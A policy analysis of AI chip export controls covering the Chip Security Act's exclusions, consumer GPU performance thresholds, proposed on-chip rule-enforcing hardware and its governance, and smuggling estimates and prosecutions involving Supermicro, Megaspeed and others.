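A shared design that anyone could use would lower this cost, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) recommends developing one as open source. A duty on users also has fixed costs, since a cloud company with five employees may need a compliance officer as much as one with 500. Vipra worries more broadly about competition, because the AI market is already concentrated and new developers would find it harder to enter if chip designers or the US government could decide what models they may train.

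### Four earlier American attempts

The United States has tried to put controls into phones, recorders, televisions and computers. All four measures relied on the companies that make the devices.

| Measure | What it asked, and of whom | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Home Recording Act (1992) | Makers and importers of digital audio recorders had to block copies of copies and pay a royalty | Still in force, but an appeals court decided in 1999 that it did not cover an MP3 player that copied music from a computer |
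| Clipper chip (1993) | The government encouraged phone makers to install its encryption chip; two federal agencies would hold the keys for use in authorised wiretaps | A researcher showed in 1994 how users could defeat the key system; few people bought the phones, and the project was dead by 1996 |
| Hollings bill (2002) | Makers of almost any hardware or software that could copy, play or retrieve digital works would have had to build in copy controls | Died in the Senate without a vote |
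| Broadcast flag (2003) | Makers of digital television receivers had to obey a signal that limited copying and sharing, from July 2005 | An appeals court struck it down in May 2005, because the communications regulator had no power over what a device does after it has received a broadcast |

The Hollings bill covered all open machines, because people could use any that the law left on the market to get around the locked ones. Zittrain agreed with this reasoning, though he thought the bill so drastic that its sponsors probably meant it as a warning. The 1992 Act, by contrast, largely left out ordinary computers. This kept the PC open, but it also made the Act almost irrelevant within a decade, because people had begun to copy music on their computers.

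A chip law involves the same trade-off. Exempting home computers protects their owners, but it also lets people evade the law if home computers can do the same job. Home computers are currently a poor substitute for a data centre full of H100s, so a narrow law is more likely to work for AI chips than it was for music.

### What the Chip Security Act leaves out

The June amendment excludes:

- chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and products that contain them;
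- microprocessors such as central processing units (CPUs), the main processors in ordinary computers, provided that they are not "graphics processing units or similar products";
- network switch chips whose main function is directing traffic;
- chips inside the United States.

The Act's definitions exclude non-data-centre chips, CPUs and switches. Commerce must also "routinely modify" the definition of a covered product so that it covers only data-centre hardware, though the Act sets no timetable. The protection for chips inside the United States is weaker because, like the clause on kill switches, it limits only what the Act itself directs Commerce to do.

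The exclusions also contain a drafting slip. They limit the meaning of "covered integrated circuit", but the requirements apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". A court would probably read the two together, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "product" to the exclusions.

The exclusion for CPUs addresses a problem that BIS's rules have already caused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products under the 2023 export controls. It found that three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 Intel Xeon server processors might need an expedited one. BIS had probably not intended this, but designers had begun adding circuits to CPUs for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses, and CSET expected more CPUs to cross the threshold. The June amendment would keep an ordinary Xeon out of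 the Chip Security Act, although the words "or similar products" leave some doubt about chips such as AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU with a graphics processor.

American owners may get chips with the check even though the law doesn't require it. Nvidia sells the same chips at home and abroad, and maintaining separate firmware for one country would cost money. Separate firmware would also help smugglers, who could buy chips in the United States that lack the check. Congress could give American owners a right to switch the check off, but a chip with the check switched off would be just as useful to a smuggler.

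### A gaming card above the limit

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 with a launch price of $1,599, shows what can happen when a rule relies on a fixed performance threshold. It performs about 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

660.6 × 8 = about 5,285 TPP

The export-control limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. BIS's first AI chip rules, in October 2022, did not cover the RTX 4090 because they applied only to chips with very fast connections to other chips. BIS dropped that condition a year later, and the RTX 4090 became a controlled product. Exporters of such consumer chips could give BIS advance notice instead of applying for a full licence, but Nvidia still made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D. CSET lists it among the chips that Nvidia created by disabling parts of existing designs. It has about 11% fewer cores, which lowers its TPP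 to roughly 4,700.

The TPP of Nvidia's fastest gaming card rose from about 2,270 in 2020 (the RTX 3090) to about 6,700 in early 2025 (the RTX 5090). Cheaper cards have improved more slowly. The $499 RTX 3070 of 2020 had a TPP of about 1,300, and the $549 RTX 5070 of 2025 has about 1,980, growth of roughly 10% a year. At that pace, a card in this price range would pass the 4,800 limit in about 2034. A limit that BIS set with data centres in mind would then cover an ordinary gaming PC.

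Home cards have fallen further behind the best data-centre chips in TPP. The RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's TPP, while the RTX 5090 has only about an eighth of the B300's. BIS could therefore exempt both cards by setting the threshold at a share of the fastest chip on sale, such as 40%. But a given amount of computing doesn't become safer when someone builds a faster chip, and it may become more dangerous as better algorithms let the same card do more. A regulator worried about what people can do with a few cards at home would want a fixed threshold, which would gradually cover more homes.

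The data-centre test in the Chip Security Act excludes the RTX 4090 regardless of its speed. The test depends on how the seller designs and markets the card, which is a weakness because buyers can ignore both. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s to fit into servers, and three of the cards together roughly match one H100 in TPP. They exchange data much more slowly than H100s, so they are a poor choice for training a large model, but they can run many smaller ones. Nvidia's licence terms also failed to keep gaming cards out of data centres. Lawmakers could address the worst of this problem by requiring sellers to check anyone who orders hundreds of cards, which would not affect a person buying one for a home computer.

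Putting controls on the cards themselves would go much further. CNAS (2024) recommended on-chip controls mainly for data-centre chips, but said limited versions might be useful on consumer cards if export controls came to cover them. By the time CNAS published this in January 2024, export controls already covered the RTX 4090, a consumer card.

### A chip that enforces changeable rules

The most ambitious proposal would build a general rule-enforcer into each AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out the idea in a short memo. Petrie and colleagues developed it in a longer report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Their version would work like this:

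1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor".
2. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can therefore measure, for example, how much computing goes into training a model.
3. The guarantee processor signs a statement about what it has measured. A company could prove that it had stayed below a limit without revealing its code, its data or the exact figure.
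4. If the firmware includes rules, the guarantee processor can also block a computation that breaks them.
5. The rules change through signed firmware updates. The chip might have to install one every three months or stop working.
6. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the chip erases its secret keys. It could also destroy itself by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

The 2024 memo suggested nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature, as one way to destroy the chip, possibly with a circuit that would set it off if the power failed. With such a circuit, a failed battery could destroy a chip that someone had bought second-hand.

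The rules could cap the size of a training run, require safety tests during training, allow a model to run only on approved chips, or require a licence for certain computations. Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence with an expiry date is the only reliable remote off-switch. An owner can block a signal that tells the chip to stop, but can't forge a licence renewal.

Nobody has built the complete system. The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that very strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance and chip owners' privacy among the problems that still need research.

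Supporters see this as a way to avoid surveillance. The memo argues that if chips check compliance themselves, governments won't need central chip registries or human inspections. CNAS (2024) also warned that preventing the misuse of AI without export controls could require intrusive monitoring.

But the guarantee processor would still have the problem Doctorow illustrated with the wheel. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't tell whether someone was looking for security flaws to repair them or to exploit them, because the computation is the same. It could enforce a limit on size fairly well, but a ban on computation for a bad purpose would also stop people from running the same computation for a good one.

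### Who would write and sign the rules

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the power to set the rules for the same hardware could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner who signs the rules can use the hardware to prove claims to customers or regulators. But if Nvidia or the US government signs them, a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has to run its machines under someone else's rules.

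For international agreements, Petrie and colleagues prefer rules that several major states must approve. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also considers controls that need agreement from several parties. Suppose five states hold keys and four must sign each update. No state could then impose a rule alone, but a small group could prevent any update:

5 − 4 + 1 = 2 states

If the chips stop working unless they receive a new update every three months, any two of the five states could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Lowering the requirement to two signatures would make a shutdown harder, since four states would have to refuse, but it would let any two states set the rules for everyone.

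The signing rules might not last, either. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. Four states could therefore agree in an emergency that one signature is enough for later updates. The designers could make the signing rules permanent, but then nobody could replace a state whose government had collapsed or whose keys had been stolen.

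Petrie and colleagues propose a partial safeguard that they compare to a bill of rights. If a licence or a set of rules expired, the chip would fall back to a permanent list of allowed uses. The list could include any work on a small cluster, or running particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. This would stop two states from shutting everything down. However, the list would be difficult to write because nobody could reliably correct a loophole later.

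They also describe a possible outcome where most chips that run finished models operate under this basic list, and users apply for a licence only to do general-purpose computing for development. That would reverse how computers work now, because someone with an idea for a new kind of program would need permission before trying it on a large cluster. Neither Doctorow nor Zittrain would call such a machine open.

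Vipra objects that the rule-makers would have too much power and no good way to prove their honesty. If the United States can impose controls on everyone's chips, other countries can't be sure it isn't making uncontrolled chips for itself or keeping a backdoor into theirs. She thinks countries need to trust one another before they agree to such controls, and that imposing the technology first would encourage rivals to build their own chips.

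Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that the design would be open source, that experts from each side could take sample chips apart, and that rules needing several states' approval would be hard for one state to use for its own political aims. They also argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose some oversight anyway, and that this system would be more private than the alternatives.

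Requiring several governments to sign the firmware protects states from each other, including from a dominant one, but it does little for a citizen if those governments all dislike the same thing, such as encrypted messages they can't read or AI models that anyone can download and modify. A ban on such models might be justified, but the people it affected would have no vote on the firmware that enforced it.

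Petrie and colleagues also offer a version that verifies claims but enforces nothing. They say it would give states no power to coerce that they don't already have. That will remain true only if the hardware can't later gain the ability to enforce rules. If the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and accepts updates, a single update could let it block the chip. Designers could prevent this by building the processor to observe the AI chip, with no circuit that could block it. Governments would then have to enforce the rules through inspections and courts.

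## Enforcing the duties and finding where they fail

A duty on chip handlers works only if someone notices violations and the penalty falls on a party that could have acted differently. The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often both happen.

### Liability with and without fault

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties for breaking the chip rules. The maximum civil penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to about $374,000 by 2025. BIS can also bar a company from exporting or receiving US goods. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

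BIS can impose most civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew about the violation. If a shipment needed a licence and had none, the exporter is liable even if its customer lied. Some civil violations require knowledge, such as selling a chip while knowing that the buyer will export it unlawfully. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

A reseller is often the exporter, so it is usually liable without fault. In one purchase that prosecutors described in October 2026, a Californian reseller bought 27 servers for $7.6 million. If he exported them without a required licence, the civil maximum would be:

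2 × $7.6 million = $15.2 million

For a small reseller, prison is probably the more serious threat.

Nvidia often sells to a server maker, and another company exports the chips. BIS would then normally have to show that Nvidia knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the chips would go somewhere unlawful. Nvidia can protect itself by investigating its customers thoroughly or by never receiving a warning about them, and the second costs much less. A duty to operate a location check would remove the advantage of not knowing, because failing to run the check would itself be a violation. BIS might also extend the 2022 FedEx ruling to Nvidia, since FedEx had only carried the goods. But BIS would have to argue that selling a chip to a server maker helps a later export in the same way as flying it abroad.

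### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of AI chip smuggling to China vary widely. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The most detailed later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

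Epoch AI reached this figure by two routes:

1. For diversion, it listed the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for cases that nobody has found. The median result was 530,000.
2. For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result was 700,000.

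It then combined the two, giving more weight to the diversion figure. That figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI estimates this share at 25% but thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The 25% estimate is little more than an informed guess, because part of the evidence for it comes from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the data centre company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the case list, or 89%. A few large customers may therefore matter much more than the many small dealers, although large schemes are more likely to attract reporters.

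Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' customs records often differ for ordinary goods too.

The newest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment, an H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts:

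1.5 million kW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 1.1 million H100s

SemiAnalysis hasn't published its chip count, and its total may include chips smuggled in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI.

Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, attributes an estimate of two million smuggled chips to Epoch AI. That figure is probably a mistake, since Epoch AI's own report gives 466,000. The article also describes an analysis by the researcher Will DePue, who found signs in the published weights of leading Chinese models that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The developers could have rented those chips abroad, so this isn't proof of smuggling.

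### Whom prosecutors have charged

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The six US cases below also have 17 defendants in total, 16 people and one small company. None is a chip designer, a foundry or a large server maker.

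The only admissions of guilt come from the Texas case, and everything in the other cases is still an allegation. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers, helped by more than $50 million in transfers from China. Two other men charged in the investigation have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

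Two of those cases concern small American sellers. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never handled any real estate and allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China. Its supplier in Alabama is among the defendants. The department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* reports that prosecutors in California charged two people with exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI lists this case as ALX Solutions.

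In the largest case, the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a server maker's co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker arranged for a Southeast Asian firm to buy $2.5 billion of servers. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When the server maker audited the buyer that August, the defendants allegedly showed its staff thousands of non-working replicas and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* identifies the server maker as Supermicro, which said the alleged conduct breached its policies. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

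A location check would have helped here, because a replica has no working chip to respond to it. The buyer also lacked the capacity to use or even store so many servers, according to the indictment. Someone at Supermicro could have asked how much electricity the buyer had.

In a fourth case the ordinary checks seem to have worked. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. The server maker called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied into the emails. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the final user, and the sale fell through. One of the defendants had signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, advises sellers to consider asking for such certificates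 and to identify the final user even when the buyer is American. The Thai order suggests that a certificate is more useful as evidence afterwards than for preventing smuggling.

The most recent US case, from October 2026, is against Greg Lui, the Californian who bought the 27 servers. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) puts the servers he allegedly smuggled to China at over $300 million. Prosecutors cited in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* say he gave American manufacturers false documents about the servers' destination and shipped the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Neither country required a licence for such sales at the time, but both have required one since November 2026.

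In 2025 Singapore used its own fraud law to charge three men with misleading server suppliers about who would use roughly $390 million of equipment (Fortune, 2025). This approach doesn't require Singapore to enforce American export rules, and it treats the supplier as a victim.

| Case | Whom prosecutors charged | Where the chips left the lawful chain | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Hao Global) | A small company, its owner and two other businessmen | Inside the United States, after sales to false customers | The sellers, and banks handling the money |
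| Florida (Janford Realtor) | Four people, including the supplier | After a sale inside the United States | Whoever sold chips to the supplier |
| California (ALX Solutions) | Two people | When they exported the chips | The companies that supplied them |
| California (Lui) | The reseller | After export to Malaysia and Singapore | The manufacturers that received his documents |
| New York (Supermicro) | Two insiders and a broker | After delivery in Southeast Asia | Supermicro's compliance staff and US inspectors |
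| Georgia (Thai orders) | Three would-be buyers | They did not leave it | The server maker and the chip designer, which both raised questions |
| Singapore | Three men | After the suppliers sold the servers | The server suppliers |

Prosecutors have not penalised a manufacturer in any of these cases. In most of them the manufacturer may have been deceived, and a large penalty for that would do little good. But no manufacturer has had to show that its checks were adequate.

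A manufacturer's employees may also have different interests from the company. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people associated with Nvidia, Supermicro and other firms of arranging unlawful exports of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. An employee who earns commission on a sale gains from it even if the company later pays a fine. A legal duty on manufacturers should therefore require someone outside the sales department to approve large orders.

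### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data centre company in Singapore that was one of Nvidia's major customers. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 processors. Nvidia itself had catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only about 86,000, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quotes:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors

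Some of these may have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. No court has found that Megaspeed or Nvidia broke the law, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. But Nvidia could have found the gap by comparing two numbers.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If it had, the government shares responsibility for those shipments.

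During 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew, according to Eastland. Nobody has established what Huang knew when he made the statement.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The affair gave outsiders another reason to doubt that Nvidia had wanted to find out. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in purchases also gave Nvidia a more ordinary reason to overlook missing chips, and it will have that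 kind of financial interest in every large customer.

Nvidia's general counsel also contacted officials about the investigation in summer 2025. In the following weeks, BIS staff were told to send any request for Nvidia through the head of their agency or get his approval first, according to anonymous sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The Justice Department later took over the case and asked BIS to pause its work. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that Nvidia improperly influenced this decision, and BIS says it follows the rules in every case.

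A rule that relied less on the judgement of Nvidia and senior officials could require a designer to compare each large customer's purchases with the chips it can locate, and to report any gap above, say, 5% within 30 days. The gap at Megaspeed was 37%. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after its investigation began.

### What BIS's inspectors can cover

BIS is a small agency for its workload. Congress gave it about $191 million in each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and about $235 million for 2026, to cover licensing and enforcement for every controlled product. It has several hundred employees, but only around a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In recent years it has made very roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks annually, on products that include machine tools and aircraft parts.

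Malaysia alone imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI processors in 2024 and 2025, by an Epoch AI estimate that Fernholz cites. Suppose they are all in servers with eight chips each, and a team of inspectors can check 200 servers a day:

275,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 200 = about 172 working days

One team could therefore count them all in about eight months, but its results for the first sites would be out of date by the time it reached the last. Inspectors who only count boxes and read labels might also accept replicas. If the designer supplied a tool for verifying each chip's identity, inspectors could test a whole building over its network and open only the servers that did not respond.

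More staff would help, but BIS was already investigating Megaspeed when the reported restrictions limited its staff, and a larger budget doesn't solve that problem. Congress could require BIS to tell it how many unexplained gaps are more than 90 days old, which would make it harder for anyone to leave a case alone.

### Chips that a duty on US manufacturers does not reach

Even a perfect duty on Nvidia and AMD would have gaps, the largest of which is probably chips already sold. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a duty on operators to register their chips would cover much of it. Registration would do nothing about chips already smuggled into China. Those will break down or become obsolete over several years, and manufacturers can speed this up a little by refusing to repair them. Nvidia told Maruccia that it provides no support or repairs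 for restricted products (*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

Resale is harder for a manufacturer to control because each sale adds an owner it has never dealt with. Nvidia says it tracks sales of older chips on secondary markets. Yet when a broker in China was arranging a $120 million order, Nvidia staff reportedly inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed, not to enforce export controls. Reselling controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so a legal duty has to stop the chips before they get there. It could require owners in other countries to register each resale, and customs officers to check the register before a server leaves the country. Malaysia said in March 2025 that it planned to tighten its rules on Nvidia chips after American pressure.

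C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also calls for checks on users after the sale. Its search of trade data found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. That is a tiny fraction of what the other estimates imply, so public records are a poor substitute for a register.

US law can do little to control chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese foundry makes. A duty on foundries outside China helps keep Huawei from obtaining dies as it did from TSMC, and a duty on toolmakers may do more. The Match Act, which Congress may pass with the Chip Security Act, would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China. Negotiators have softened one part of the bill, which would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China. Toolmakers would now need US permission to do so.

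For now, China's limited chip production limits this leak. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that defects and the division of supply among many developers made large training runs on Huawei's chips much harder but not impossible. If Huawei overcomes these problems, controls on American chips will lose much of their effect in China, and only an agreement with Beijing could put similar controls on Huawei's chips.

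Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a task needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Take a task that needs 758 H100s today, the number that crosses BIS's threshold for data centres. At the slower rate:

758 ÷ 3 = 253 H100s after one year

253 ÷ 3 = 84 H100s after two years

At the faster rate, it would need only 13 after one year. No company that handles chips can prevent this. BIS could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more harmless users.

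Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It proposes adding controls on who can use advanced models, and for what. These would put duties on AI developers and cloud companies, and could help with models that people use over the internet, but not with models that people can download and run on their own computers.

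The argument is stronger against a fixed limit on dangerous abilities than against an attempt to keep a lead. A country with ten times as many chips can use the same efficient algorithms and still do ten times as much computing. But that country's larger supply doesn't prevent someone else from building a single dangerous model.

### How to tell whether an allocation works

The share of chips accounted for is the most direct measure. An operator or designer should be able to report how many covered chips went to each country and how many responded to a check or appeared in an inspection in the last three months. For Megaspeed, the share was about 63%. Counting licences or completed forms is a poor substitute because a smuggler can have perfect paperwork. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the US government can't know how Chinese companies use computing power without something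 like a know-your-customer scheme, so the figures should include who rents the chips.

Black-market prices are an independent check on whether the duties work. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a new duty makes smuggling harder, this premium should rise. It would also rise if Chinese demand grew, so a regulator should compare it with the price of renting chips lawfully.

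Detection has been slow. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the spring 2025 shipments and the charges, and Lui's alleged scheme began in 2023, three years before his arrest. Investigators knew about some of this before the public did. Still, a weekly location check with a month allowed for repairs should trigger an alert in about five weeks, when some of the chips may still be in a warehouse.

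False alarms are more difficult to judge, because their share rises as a control succeeds. Imagine 2 million covered chips abroad and a check that flags 90% of the diverted chips and 1% of the others. The table shows what happens if diversion falls from 3% to 0.1%:

| | 3% diverted | 0.1% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips flagged | 54,000 | 1,800 |
| Other chips flagged | 19,400 | 19,980 |
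| Share of alarms that are genuine | 74% | 8% |

Smuggling would have fallen by 97%, but a critic could still cite the second column to call the check useless. BIS should therefore publish the percentage of chips that haven't been smuggled but are flagged anyway, because that figure doesn't depend on the amount of smuggling.

The technology itself may be cheap. Transformer reports estimates, from researchers who favour location checks, that a firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Spread over the same 2 million chips:

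100 × $25,000 ÷ 2 million = $1.25 a chip each year

500 × $25,000 ÷ 2 million = $6.25 a chip each year

Handling false alarms could cost as much as the servers. If each of the 19,980 false alarms takes $500 of working time, the total is about $10 million, or another $5 a chip. Even if both costs were ten times higher, they would be small compared with a chip's $40,000 price.

Whoever has the legal duty won't necessarily bear the cost. Nvidia could add $10 to the price of a chip and hardly any buyer would notice. A licence requirement costs the exporter some paperwork, but its customer has to wait. Suppose a university in Kuala Lumpur waits 60 days for one server and meanwhile rents eight chips at $2 an hour each:

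8 × 24 × 60 × $2 = $23,040

If a location check costing $10 a chip persuaded BIS to issue the licence in a week, the university would pay $80 and save about $20,000 in rent.
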